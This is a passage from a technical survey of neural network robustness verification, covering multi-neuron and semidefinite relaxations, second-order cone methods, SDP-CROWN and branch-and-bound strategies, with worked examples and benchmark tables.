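| DeepPoly | 202 | 751 s |
| Joint constraints for selected neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| Joint constraints for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

The selective method solved 99 more queries than DeepPoly, but 65 of those came from a single network, so the size of the gain may differ on other networks. The average times are hard to compare because they cover different sets of solved queries. The selective method also finishes with linear programs that include the negated property, as in Ehlers' procedure, so the joint constraints may not account for the whole improvement. On one network, with softmax and products, the version with nearly all neurons solved all 36 queries but took almost two hours per query. The selective method solved 29 of them and DeepPoly solved 10. The tighter bounds help, but on most of these networks they took too long to compute.

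### What no convex relaxation can bound exactly

The earlier theorems on intervals concern whether every function has at least one network that suits the analysis. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) studies this question for tighter relaxations and requires exact bounds on every input box. It considers continuous piecewise linear functions, the functions that ReLU networks compute.

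For functions of one variable, the results are mostly positive. The absolute value is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On [−1, 1], interval analysis bounds it by 2, but the linear upper bounds on the two ReLUs, ½x + ½ and −½x + ½, add up to 1, the exact maximum. The paper proves that both the triangle and DeepPoly can be exact for every convex piecewise linear function of one variable, given a suitable network. The triangle is exact for exponentially more such networks than DeepPoly. Multi-neuron relaxations can be exact for every piecewise linear function of one variable, convex or not, with a single layer.

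The triangle relaxation is already loose for max(x1, x2), which a network can compute as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). When both inputs range over [0, 1], the upper line gives ½(x1 + x2) + ½, which reaches 1.5 although the true maximum is 1. Another network computes the average of the inputs plus half their absolute difference, and its bound is also 1.5. The paper proves that some functions of several inputs, even convex ones that never decrease in any input, have no ReLU network whose triangle bounds are exact on every box. This theorem doesn't extend to the relaxation of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, which gives ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2 and so the exact maximum of 1 for the first network.

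Joint constraints have a limit too. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that multi-neuron relaxations are also incomplete for general ReLU networks, and call this a universal convex barrier. A small network shows how the gap can arise. For x in [−1, 1], let

a1 = ReLU(x), a2 = ReLU(−x), y = a1 − ReLU(a1 − a2).

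The output y is the smaller of a1 and a2, and one of them is always zero, so y = 0 for every input. The pairs (a1, a2) that the first layer produces form an L shape, from (1, 0) to (0, 0) to (0, 1). Any convex set that contains these pairs also contains (½, ½), where y would be ½. So a method that encloses the first layer's outputs in a convex set before it analyses the second layer can't prove that y is at most 0.4, however many neurons it considers together within a layer.

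Mao and colleagues prove two ways around this barrier. One is to split the input region into convex parts. In the example, splitting at x = 0 is enough, because each half of the L is a straight line and y is exactly 0 on both. Single-neuron relaxations can also use splitting, but may need more parts. For the small network with maximum 2, splitting the input square into four equal squares lowers the triangle bound only to 2.5, while the joint constraint gives 2 without splitting.

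The other way is to add neurons that leave the function unchanged but make the relaxation exact. Mao and colleagues show that a polynomial number of such ReLU neurons is enough for multi-neuron relaxations, and that single-neuron relaxations can't achieve this. The cap y′ = 2 − ReLU(2 − y), which made interval analysis exact on the small network, doesn't contradict this result, because it works only for a region whose maximum is already known.

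This second result can't give a fast exact verifier unless P = NP, because even approximating a ReLU network's maximum is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, either designing the extra neurons or solving the multi-neuron relaxation of the larger network takes more than polynomial time in the worst case.

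## Semidefinite relaxation

The joint constraints described so far apply to small groups of neurons, which a verifier has to choose in advance. Semidefinite relaxation links all the neurons at once by giving the product of every two neuron values its own variable and placing one condition on the matrix of these products. The convex relaxation barrier therefore doesn't limit it. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced the version that most later work builds on.

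### From ReLUs to a matrix of products

Three conditions define a = ReLU(z) exactly:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a(a − z) = 0.

The equation means that a must equal either 0 or z, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. A range l ≤ x ≤ u can also be written as a quadratic constraint, (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, or x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. Verification then becomes the problem of maximising a linear function under linear and quadratic constraints. This reformulation is exact, so the problem is still hard.

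The next step replaces each product with a variable. For the small network, let v = (1, x1, x2, a1, a2), and let P be the 5 × 5 matrix of all products of two coordinates of v. Write P[a1·x1] for the entry that holds a1·x1, and P[a1] for the entry that holds 1·a1. The constraints are now linear in the entries of P:

P[1] = 1,

P[a1] ≥ 0, P[a1] ≥ P[x1] + P[x2],

P[a1²] = P[a1·x1] + P[a1·x2],

P[x1²] ≤ 1, P[x2²] ≤ 1.

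The constraints for a2 are the same with the sign of x2 reversed. In deeper networks, the program also contains the quadratic range constraint for every hidden neuron that feeds another layer, so a faster method must first compute bounds on those neurons.

These linear constraints don't require the entries to behave like products. For example, they allow P[x1] = 1 and P[x1²] = 0. A matrix P with P[1] = 1 equals vvᵀ for some vector v exactly when it has rank one and is positive semidefinite. Positive semidefinite means that wᵀPw ≥ 0 for every vector w. When P = vvᵀ, wᵀPw is (w·v)², so semidefiniteness requires the square of any linear combination of the variables to be nonnegative.

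Only the rank condition is non-convex, so Raghunathan and colleagues drop it. The result is a semidefinite program, which has a linear objective, linear constraints and a positive semidefinite matrix as its variable. Every actual run of the network still gives a matrix that satisfies the remaining constraints, so the program's maximum is an upper bound on the true maximum.

Every positive semidefinite matrix P with P[1] = 1 and rank greater than 1 is a weighted average of the product matrices of several vectors v, each with first coordinate 1. The program requires only the average to satisfy the constraints, so the individual vectors may violate them.

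### The bound on the small network

Let d = a1 − a2. Adding the equations a1² = a1(x1 + x2) and a2² = a2(x1 − x2) and rearranging gives

(y − x1)² + (d − x2)² = x1² + x2².

The right-hand side averages at most 2, so the average of (y − x1)² is at most 2 and the average of y − x1 is at most √2. Since x1 averages at most 1,

y ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414.

This proves that y is at most 2.5, which the linear program's bound of 3 could not. If each input ranges over [−ε, ε] instead, the bound is 2.414·ε, so the certified radius for this property rises from the linear program's 0.83 to about 1.04. The true radius is 1.25.

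The relaxation can't give a lower bound than 1 + √2, because the average of these two vectors satisfies every constraint:

| | x1 | x2 | a1 | a2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First vector | 1 | 1 | 1.707 | 0.707 | 2.414 |
| Second vector | 1 | −1 | 0.707 | 1.707 | 2.414 |
| Average | 1 | 0 | 1.207 | 1.207 | 2.414 |

In exact form, a1 = (1 + √2 + x2)/2 and a2 = (1 + √2 − x2)/2. The averages satisfy all the constraints. Both x1² and x2² average 1, as allowed. The average of a1 is 1.207, which is above both 0 and the average of z1, which is 1. The average of a1² is (2.914 + 0.5)/2 = 1.707, which equals the average of a1·z1, (1.707 × 2 + 0.707 × 0)/2 = 1.707. The constraints on a2 hold by symmetry, and the matrix is positive semidefinite because it is an average of product matrices.

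Neither vector comes from running the network. At (1, 1) the first neuron outputs 2 instead of 1.707, and at (1, −1) it outputs 0 instead of 0.707. The product a1(a1 − z1), which should be zero, is −0.5 for the first vector and +0.5 for the second, so the two errors cancel. No other input produces this matrix either, because the matrix has P[x2] = 0 and P[x2²] = 1, and an input with x2 = 0 would have x2² = 0.

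### What separate triangles miss

The linear program reaches its bound of 3 at x = (1, 0), where it allows both neurons to output 1.5. The semidefinite program links the two outputs through the equation above, so that the single quantity x1² + x2² limits them jointly.

The semidefinite program's advantage over the linear program grows with the size of the layer. Raghunathan and colleagues analyse m neurons with d inputs in [−1, 1] and random weights of −1 or +1, taking the sum of the neurons as the output. At x = 0, each triangle allows an output of d/2, so the linear program's bound is at least md/2. In the semidefinite program, the equations a_i² = a_i·z_i add up to ‖a‖² = a·Wx. The right-hand side is at most ‖a‖·‖W‖·√d, where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a vector, so ‖a‖ is at most ‖W‖·√d. The sum of the neurons is at most √m·‖a‖, and ‖W‖ is about √m + √d for random signs, so the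 bound on the sum is of order m√d + d√m. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, this is roughly 63,000, compared with at least 500,000 for the linear program.

For a single neuron, the semidefinite relaxation is no better than the triangle and often worse. If z ranges over [l, u], it allows outputs up to

½·(z + √((l + u)z − lu)).

This curve meets the triangle's upper line at z = l and z = u. Between those points it lies above the line, unless l = −u, when the two coincide. With l = −1 and u = 3, the upper bound at z = 0 is 0.87 from the curve and 0.75 from the triangle. Later verifiers therefore add the triangle's upper line to the semidefinite program.

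### Results on differently trained networks

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the relaxation on three MNIST networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The first two each have one hidden layer of 500 neurons and were trained to minimise a certified bound, based on the network's gradient for one and on a linear program for the other. The third has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons and was trained on adversarial examples. The table shows the share of 1,000 random test images that each method failed to certify, including any that the network misclassifies without a perturbation.

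| Method | Trained on gradient bound | Trained on linear program | Trained on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Linear program | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Gradient bound | 35% | 93% | – |
| Attack succeeded | 15% | 18% | 9% |

The linear program and the gradient bound each work well only on the network trained for them. The semidefinite program does better than either, even on those two, although none of the three networks was trained for it. The linear program's results are uneven partly because about 75% of the hidden neurons were unstable in the first network, compared with 20% in the second.

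The 100% in the last column is partly due to loose intermediate bounds, which both programs took from interval arithmetic. The semidefinite program also depends on these bounds. Without the range constraints on hidden neurons, it left more than 90% of the images uncertified.

The attack left an average margin of 4.5 for the images that the semidefinite program certified but only 1.2 for the others, so some of the uncertified images may not be robust to a stronger attack.

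### Making the program smaller

The matrix has about n² entries for a network with n neurons. General-purpose solvers use interior-point methods, which solve a large system of equations at every step. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, put the running time of these methods at order n⁶ and their memory at order n⁴. A network with 10,000 activations would need about 10 petabytes of memory. Even for the small networks in the table above, the semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image, compared with five minutes for the linear program.

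DeepSDP, by Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, extended the method to other activation functions by describing them with quadratic inequalities. For example, a = tanh(z) always lies between 0 and z, so a(a − z) ≤ 0. DeepSDP still relied on interior-point solvers, so it didn't remove the limit on network size.

In 2021, Batten and colleagues split the matrix into smaller ones. The constraints only multiply values from the same layer or adjacent layers, so the program needs just one matrix for each pair of adjacent layers, with equal entries where two matrices overlap. For a network with 784 inputs and nine hidden layers of 100 neurons, this replaces a matrix with 1,685 rows by one with 885 rows and eight with 201 rows. Because the pairs of layers form a chain, matrices that agree on their overlaps can always be combined into a full positive semidefinite matrix, so the decomposition doesn't loosen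 the bound.

The time saved allows tighter constraints. In 2022, Lan and colleagues added inequalities formed by multiplying pairs of valid linear inequalities. In the small network, a1 − z1 and a2 − z2 are both nonnegative, so their product must be too. The two vectors in the earlier table give a product of −0.207. Their average is the only matrix that reaches 1 + √2, so adding this inequality lowers the bound.

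### A first-order solver

Dathathri and colleagues kept the original relaxation and replaced the solver. They multiply the constraints by nonnegative multipliers and add them to the objective, which turns it into a quadratic function

c + ½·vᵀMv,

where c and M depend on the multipliers and v again contains 1 and all the neuron values, scaled to lie in [−1, 1]. Let κ be a list of nonnegative numbers, one for each coordinate of v. If diag(κ) − M is positive semidefinite, where diag(κ) is the matrix with κ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then

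vᵀMv ≤ κ₀·v₀² + κ₁·v₁² + … ≤ κ₀ + κ₁ + …,

so c plus half the sum of κ is an upper bound. If the matrix isn't positive semidefinite, the solver finds its most negative eigenvalue and adds the size of that eigenvalue to every κ, which corrects the problem. As with the dual of the linear program, every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, so the solver can stop early.

The solver never stores the matrix M, because it estimates the smallest eigenvalue with the Lanczos algorithm, which only needs to multiply M by vectors. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a forward and backward pass through the network, and memory grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The estimate can be slightly wrong, which could make the bound false, so the final bound uses an exact eigenvalue computation. On a large convolutional network, the exact computation took five minutes and the estimate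 took 0.2 seconds.

The next table gives certified accuracy on 500 test images for networks whose training didn't aim at verification.

| Network | ℓ∞ radius | Attack failed | First-order semidefinite | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, ordinary training | 0.05 | 46.6% | 28.0% | 1.8% |
| MNIST, fully connected, adversarial training | 0.1 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 26.6% |
| MNIST, convolutional, adversarial training | 0.1 | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
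| CIFAR10, smaller convolutional | 2/255 | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR10, larger convolutional | 2/255 | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

The solver doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the first-order version also used CROWN's tighter bounds on the hidden neurons. The interior-point version had certified 82% on the second network, and with matching set-ups the first-order results were slightly worse than the interior-point solver's. Computation remained slow, with a limit of about three hours per instance on a GPU for the convolutional networks. On the larger CIFAR10 network, with about 20,000 activations, the gap to the attack is 31 percentage points, compared with 13 on the smaller one. Dathathri and colleagues found that the gap widened further with network size.

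The same solver handles quadratic properties without further approximation. Dathathri and colleagues applied it to a decoder that reconstructs MNIST images from a short code, and tried to prove that the squared reconstruction error stays below a threshold when the code changes. For half of the test images, they proved this for changes about 50 times as large as interval analysis could handle.

The low-rank factorisation of Burer and Monteiro also saves memory. It writes P = YYᵀ, where Y has only a few columns, so P is automatically positive semidefinite. The optimal matrix for the small network is the average of two vectors' outer products, so two columns are enough. But the problem in Y is no longer convex, and a solver may stop at a local maximum below the program's true maximum. That value isn't a valid upper bound, so the verifier needs a separate proof that the solution is optimal, usually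 a set of multipliers like those above. Chiu and Zhang applied this approach to the standard semidefinite program in 2023.

### One program for all classes

The usual formulation solves a separate program for each wrong class. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, combine them by giving each wrong class j a variable β_j that is 0 or 1, with exactly one of them equal to 1. They then minimise

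y_c − Σ β_j·y_j,

whose minimum is the smallest margin over all wrong classes. The products of β_j with neuron values go into the last of the layerwise matrices. Boyer and colleagues also remove stable active neurons by substituting their linear formulas into later layers. This creates products between distant layers, which they bound by linear inequalities, so the smaller program can be looser.

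They compared the combined program with Batten and colleagues' layerwise program and with the version that adds product inequalities. The table gives the number of correctly classified images each method certified and the average time per image.

| Network | Combined program | Layerwise | Layerwise with product inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9 × 100 | 25 of 96 (5,896 s) | 41 of 96 (559 s) | 41 of 96 (3,699 s) |
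| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 71 of 100 (5,054 s) | 56 of 100 (906 s) | 56 of 100 (12,184 s) |
| CIFAR100, fully connected | 121 of 139 (2,091 s) | 72,136 s for one image | 92,776 s for one image |

With ten classes, the combined program is slower than the plain layerwise method on both networks and certifies fewer images on the first. With the 100 classes of CIFAR100, it is about 35 times as fast as the layerwise method. The CIFAR100 result is weak evidence of useful robustness because the network classified only 139 of 1,000 images correctly and the radius was 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level. On the 9 × 200 network, the original program without decomposition averaged 48,817 seconds per image, so the layerwise method alone reduced the time by a factor of more than 50.

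### The exact completely positive program

The semidefinite bound on the small network is too high because errors of opposite sign cancel in the average. The errors couldn't cancel if every term in the average had to be nonnegative. Brown and colleagues used this idea in 2022 to write ReLU verification as an exact convex program.

First, split each pre-activation into p = a and n = a − z. Then z = p − n, and the ReLU conditions become p ≥ 0, n ≥ 0 and p·n = 0. Collect these variables, together with suitably split inputs and the slack in each inequality, in a vector λ with no negative coordinates. Let Λ be the matrix that stands for the products of its coordinates. The program maximises a linear function of λ subject to

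rᵀλ = q and rᵀΛr = q² for every linear equation r·λ = q of the network,

Λ[p·n] = 0 for every neuron,

and the condition that the full matrix, with 1, λ and Λ as its blocks, is completely positive. A matrix is completely positive if it equals BBᵀ for some matrix B with no negative entries.

When the input region is bounded, such a matrix is an average of product matrices of vectors with nonnegative coordinates. The products p·n are therefore nonnegative, and since they average to zero, each is zero. The two conditions on each linear equation give r·λ mean q and zero variance, so every vector satisfies the equation. Every vector therefore describes an actual run of the network, and the average of their outputs can't exceed the true maximum.

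The program is convex but intractable, because even testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. The difficulty has moved from the ReLUs to the condition on the matrix. A practical substitute is to require only that the matrix be doubly nonnegative, meaning positive semidefinite with no negative entries. Doubly nonnegative matrices include all completely positive matrices and some others, so the bound is still valid. In the small network, this condition imposes (a1 − z1)(a2 − z2) ≥ 0, which the earlier optimum violates.

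In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) solve this relaxation with a two-column factorisation. The extra constraints make optimality harder to prove, because many sets of multipliers can fit the same solution and the set the solver returns may not prove that it is optimal, so they search for one that does. On small random networks, the factorised method matched the exact maximum in 95% of cases, and the relaxation itself was exact in all but two instances.

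The networks in these tests had two inputs and only a few small hidden layers. Finding the multipliers still requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original, so the complete method doesn't yet scale. Whether the relaxation stays this tight on large trained networks is an open question.

### Second-order cone relaxations

A cheaper option keeps only part of the semidefinite condition. In a positive semidefinite matrix, every 2 × 2 block with diagonal entries p and r and off-diagonal entry q satisfies

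p ≥ 0, r ≥ 0, q² ≤ p·r.

These are second-order cone constraints, which solvers handle much faster than a condition on the whole matrix. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) adds them to the triangle relaxation for selected pairs of variables. It also bounds each selected product by linear inequalities that follow from the ranges of its two factors.

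In the small network, x2 ≥ −1 and a1 ≤ 2, so (1 + x2)(2 − a1) ≥ 0, which gives a1·x2 ≤ 2 + 2·x2 − a1. Since a1·x1 ≤ a1,

a1² = a1·x1 + a1·x2 ≤ 2 + 2·x2.

Similarly, a2² ≤ 2 − 2·x2. The squares add up to at most 4, so y ≤ 2√2 ≈ 2.83. The relaxation reaches this value at x = (1, 0) with a1 = a2 = √2, even if it includes every pair. This bound is below the linear program's 3 but above the semidefinite bound of 2.41, and it does not settle whether y is at most 2.5.

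On an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, Maleki and colleagues obtained these results:

| Method | Certified accuracy | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 12.3% | – |
| Second-order cone | 52.3% | 0.31 min |
| Semidefinite program | 86.2% | 329 min |
| Cheapest first, class by class | 86.2% | 45 min |
| Attack failed | 90.0% | – |

The second-order cone program is about 1,000 times as fast as the semidefinite program but leaves many more images uncertified. For each wrong class, the fourth method tries the linear program first, then the second-order cone program, and uses the semidefinite program only if both fail. It certifies as many images as the semidefinite program in about one-seventh of the time.

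Maleki and colleagues also compared the second-order method with α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, on convolutional networks trained for verification. The percentages of images that the two methods certified were usually within about two points of each other, and one point is three of the 300 MNIST images. Running times were similar on MNIST, but on CIFAR10 the second-order method took about two and a half times as long. On two MNIST networks at a larger radius, α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on a 12 GB GPU, while the second-order method finished and certified about 8% of the images.

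### Why ℓ2 regions benefit most

An ℓ2 ball is a single quadratic inequality, which the matrix P can represent directly. Suppose the inputs of the small network range over the disc x1² + x2² ≤ 1 instead of the square. The true maximum is still 2, at (1, 0). Each pre-activation now ranges over [−√2, √2], and the triangles give

y ≤ x1 + √2 ≤ 2.414.

In the semidefinite argument, the right-hand side x1² + x2² is now at most 1 instead of 2, so y − x1 is at most 1 and y is at most 2, which is the true maximum. On the square, the same relaxation closed only about 60% of the gap between the linear bound and the true maximum.

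Linear methods describe an ℓ∞ input box exactly, so semidefinite constraints help only by linking neurons. For an ℓ2 input ball, semidefinite constraints can also remove much of the looseness caused by enclosing the ball's image in a box.

SDP-CROWN, which Hong-Ming Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, brings this advantage into bound propagation. It keeps the slopes of α-CROWN and reduces the constant term. In the disc example, the upper lines have slope ½, and since ReLU(z) = ½z + ½|z|, the bound

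a1 + a2 ≤ ½(z1 + z2) + h

holds if h is at least the largest value of ½(|z1| + |z2|). Over the box this is √2, but the pairs (z1, z2) really form a disc of radius √2, where it is only 1. To find such an h, take any positive number θ. Then ½|z| ≤ ½θz² + 1/(8θ), and adding this inequality for both neurons shows that h = θ + 1/(4θ) is valid. With θ = ½ this gives h = 1 and proves y ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2. For n neurons whose pre-activations fill a ball of radius r around zero, h falls from nr/2 to √n·r/2, a factor of about 32 for 1,000 neurons.

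The verifier optimises θ together with the slopes, and the rest of the backward pass is unchanged. However, SDP-CROWN describes each layer's pre-activations by an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. If z1 = x1 + 0.1·x2 and z2 = x1 − 0.1·x2 on the unit disc, the image is a thin ellipse along the diagonal, with half-lengths of 1.41 and 0.14. SDP-CROWN encloses it in a circle of radius 1.41, which is ten times too wide perpendicular to the diagonal.

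The affine-image extension by Chiu and colleagues keeps the tilted ellipse. An exact treatment would require a semidefinite condition on a dense matrix, which they replace with a stricter condition that is easier to check. The replacement uses the fact that no eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix exceeds the largest row sum, computed with the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries. Rescaling the rows and columns can tighten this test, so the verifier optimises the scaling. It also chooses the slopes freely instead of taking them from α-CROWN. In a convolutional layer, most entries of the matrix are zero, which keeps the computation manageable on a GPU.

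Chiu and colleagues compared the methods by certified accuracy for ℓ2 regions. BICCOS, in the table, is a verifier that adds branch and bound and cutting planes to linear bounds, and it was given 150 seconds per instance. Only the first of the six networks was trained to limit its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs.

| Network | ℓ2 radius | Attack failed | α-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branch and bound |
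|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.3 | 84% | 0% | 0% | 79.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| MNIST, small, ordinary training | 0.15 | 98% | 3% | 30.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% |
| MNIST, small, adversarial training | 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% | 3.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR10, small, ordinary training | 8/255 | 75.5% | 5% | 25% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5% | 0.5% | 13.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% |
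| CIFAR10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 53% | 0.5% | 13.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% |

Chiu and colleagues report improvements of 17 to 57.5 percentage points on the last five networks over the best earlier method for each. With branch and bound, the gains are 27 to 63.5 points. The affine-image method took 4 to 25 seconds per image without branch and bound, compared with about 8 seconds for SDP-CROWN.

The first row is weaker evidence for semidefinite methods than it seems, because a simple bound that multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants certified 77% of the images on that network in one second each. The same bound certified none on the other five networks, so their results are better evidence for the affine-image method. In these experiments, Chiu and colleagues applied the affine-image constraint only to the first layer, where the ellipse describes the pre-activations exactly.

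Full semidefinite programs also bring large gains over linear programs for ℓ∞ regions (see the earlier tables), but they can take minutes or hours per image. For ℓ2 regions, the gains take only seconds to obtain. However, the radii of the two kinds of region aren't directly comparable. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so an ℓ2 change of 32/255 could alter one coordinate by 32 grey levels or, if spread evenly, every coordinate by about 0.6 of a level.

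## When the bound does not decide: attack, tighten or split

When a verifier returns "unknown", the first step is to search for an input that violates the condition, because this takes much less computation than a tighter relaxation. Finding a violation settles the instance. The first candidate is the input at which the linear bound is worst, and running the real network on it once shows whether it violates the condition. If it doesn't, a projected gradient attack can start from that input and from random ones.

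Li and colleagues compared this candidate with two alternatives. A linear programming solver finds the exact worst point of the relaxation, but it usually runs on a CPU and would slow down a verifier that bounds thousands of cases at once on a GPU. An attack is fast, but when it fails, the input it returns doesn't show where the relaxation is loose.

A failed attack still gives a useful number. Let u be the certified upper bound, T the threshold in the property and v the highest output that the attack reached. The true maximum lies between v and u, and a proof has to bring the bound down from u to T. The fraction

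(u − T)/(u − v)

is the share of the visible gap that a better method must close. For the small network u = 3, v = 2 and T = 2.5, so the share is one half. A share close to 1 means that the attack has almost reached the threshold. A longer attack may then succeed, and if the property is true after all, only a nearly exact method can prove it. With a share of 0.1, a few steps of slope optimisation may be enough.

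### Finding where the precision goes

The backward pass contains enough information to trace the gap to individual neurons. Let L(x) be the linear upper bound and c_i the coefficient of neuron i's output in the backward pass. Let e_i(x) be the vertical distance between the ReLU and the line that replaced it, measured at the pre-activation that the real network has on input x. Every other step of the pass is exact, so

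L(x) − y(x) = |c_1|·e_1(x) + |c_2|·e_2(x) + …,

with one term for each unstable neuron. At the small network's worst point, (1, 0), both coefficients are 1 and both pre-activations are 1. The upper lines have height 1.5 there and the ReLUs output 1, so each neuron contributes 0.5. Together they account for the whole distance between 3 and 2.

The width of a neuron's bounds is a poor substitute for this calculation. Li and colleagues give the example of two neurons with equal coefficients and bounds [−2, 18] and [−4, 4]. If their pre-activations at the worst point are 8 and 0 respectively, the upper line is too high by 1 for the wide neuron and by 2 for the narrow one.

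Adding up the terms by layer shows which layers lose the most precision. A large total in one layer can come from the ReLU relaxation or from overly wide pre-activation bounds. To tell these apart, one can attack a neuron in that layer instead of the output, searching for inputs that make its pre-activation as large or as small as possible. If the certified range is [−8, 8] and the attack reaches −7 and 7, the bounds are nearly exact. If it reaches only −1 and 1, the bounds from earlier layers are probably too loose, and tightening them would improve the bounds in every later layer.

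The number of unstable neurons also matters. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Clip-and-Verify* that U unstable ReLUs allow up to 2ᵁ combinations of states, so each neuron that tighter bounds make stable halves the worst-case number of combinations.

### Choosing the next method

Slope optimisation is the natural first step because it only repeats the backward pass. It reduces errors that come from lower lines. An upper line has no adjustable slope, so its error shrinks only if l and u move closer together, if another constraint excludes the bad combination of values, or if a split removes the line. On the small network, the whole gap comes from upper lines whose l and u are already exact over the square, so optimising slopes would not narrow it.

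In a deep network, the hidden layers' bounds are usually worth tightening before the output's. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Beta-CROWN* that giving every hidden neuron its own slopes requires on the order of L²d² variables for L layers of d neurons. They let the neurons of a layer share slopes, which reduces this to L²d. On small fully connected MNIST networks, they spent 80% of the time budget computing some hidden bounds with mixed-integer programming before splitting. They found that this helped, but it would take too long on large networks.

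For ℓ∞ regions, splitting has a better record than semidefinite bounds or joint constraints. Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN, their branch-and-bound method, with the first-order semidefinite solver of Dathathri and colleagues and with PRIMA, which uses joint constraints. The networks are convolutional, with a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR10. The table gives certified accuracy:

| Network | CROWN or DeepPoly | Semidefinite | PRIMA | β-CROWN (time per image) | Attack failed |
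|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 1.0% | 43.4% | 44.5% | 70.5% (21 s) | 76.5% |
| CIFAR10, CNN-A-Adv | 35.5% | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.0% (6 s) | 50.0% |
| CIFAR10, CNN-B-Adv | 21.5% | 32.8% | 38.0% | 46.5% (32 s) | 65.0% |
| CIFAR10, CNN-A-Mix | 23.5% | 39.6% | 37.5% | 41.5% (50 s) | 53.0% |

The semidefinite solver took more than 20 hours per image. Its figures come from the original paper, which used a different sample of images, so differences of two or three points mean little. The differences on the first and third networks are too large to be explained by the change of sample.

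The order is reversed for ℓ2 regions, where the ellipsoid-based bounds should come first. In the previous section's experiments, the affine-image method certified far more images without splitting than BICCOS did with splitting.

Joint constraints are most promising when the largest error terms come from a few neurons in one layer that share inputs. They also work well with splitting, since a constraint found once can tighten many of the split cases.

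### Cascades from cheap to costly

When there are many instances to verify, most may not need a computationally intensive method. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) runs the verifier that needs the least computation first, and moves on to a more intensive one only if the first fails to certify the input. Every stage is sound, so a proof from any one of them is enough, and the cascade certifies every input that any of its stages can certify.

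One experiment tested a cascade, a linear program followed by a semidefinite program, on two MNIST networks with 500 hidden neurons each, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The linear program alone certified 42% of the images on the first network and 82% on the second. The semidefinite program alone certified 88% on both, at 329 minutes per image. The cascade also certified 88% on both, with reported times of 191 and 59 minutes. An attack broke 10% of the images on the first network, so its robust accuracy lies between 88% and 90%. On the second network the attack broke 12%, so every image was either certified or broken.

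The reported times are exactly 58% and 18% of 329 minutes, the shares of images that the linear program could not certify. They therefore seem to have been calculated from those shares, with the linear program's own time counted as zero, rather than measured separately. They will be too low if the semidefinite solver takes longer than average on those images.

A cascade can also consist of looser and tighter versions of one relaxation. Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues removed constraints from the semidefinite program to get two faster versions:

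| Version, first network | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest constraints | 42% | 104 min |
| Some constraints restored | 88% | 152 min |
| Full program | 88% | 329 min |
| All three in turn | 88% | 231 min |

The three-stage cascade is faster than the full program but slower than the middle version alone, which certifies just as many images. A stage reduces the total time only if it takes less time than it saves, on average, in later stages. Here the first stage takes 104 minutes and lets 42% of the images skip the second stage, which takes 152 minutes, so it saves only 64 minutes on average. A trial on a few dozen images would show this before the full run.

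A cascade can certify more images than its best single stage when the stages fail on different images. In one test by Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, the linear program certified 14% of the images, the semidefinite program 22%, and the two together 36%. The semidefinite solver should have certified every image that the linear program did, but it failed to converge on some images.

Restarting all nine margins of an image because one failed also wastes computation. For one image of an 8, a looser semidefinite program proved every margin except the one against class 2, so only that margin needed the tighter program. The class-by-class cascade in the previous section avoids this waste.

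### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound applies an incomplete verifier repeatedly. If the bound on a region doesn't settle the property, the method divides the region into cases that together cover it and bounds each one. It sets aside the cases it proves and divides the others again. Proving every case proves the property. At any point, the worst bound among the current cases is valid for the whole region, so a search that stops early still gives a sound bound.

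A verifier can split the range of an input, or it can split on the sign of a neuron's pre-activation. After a sign split, the neuron is active in one case and inactive in the other, and neither case needs the triangle for it. These are the triangle bounds for the small network:

| Split | Upper bound in each case | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| x1 at 0 | 4/3, 8/3 | 8/3 |
| x1 at 0, then x2 at 0 where x1 ≥ 0 | 4/3, 5/2, 5/2 | 5/2 |
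| Sign of z1 | 2, 3 | 3 |
| Sign of z1, then sign of z2 where z1 ≥ 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 2 |

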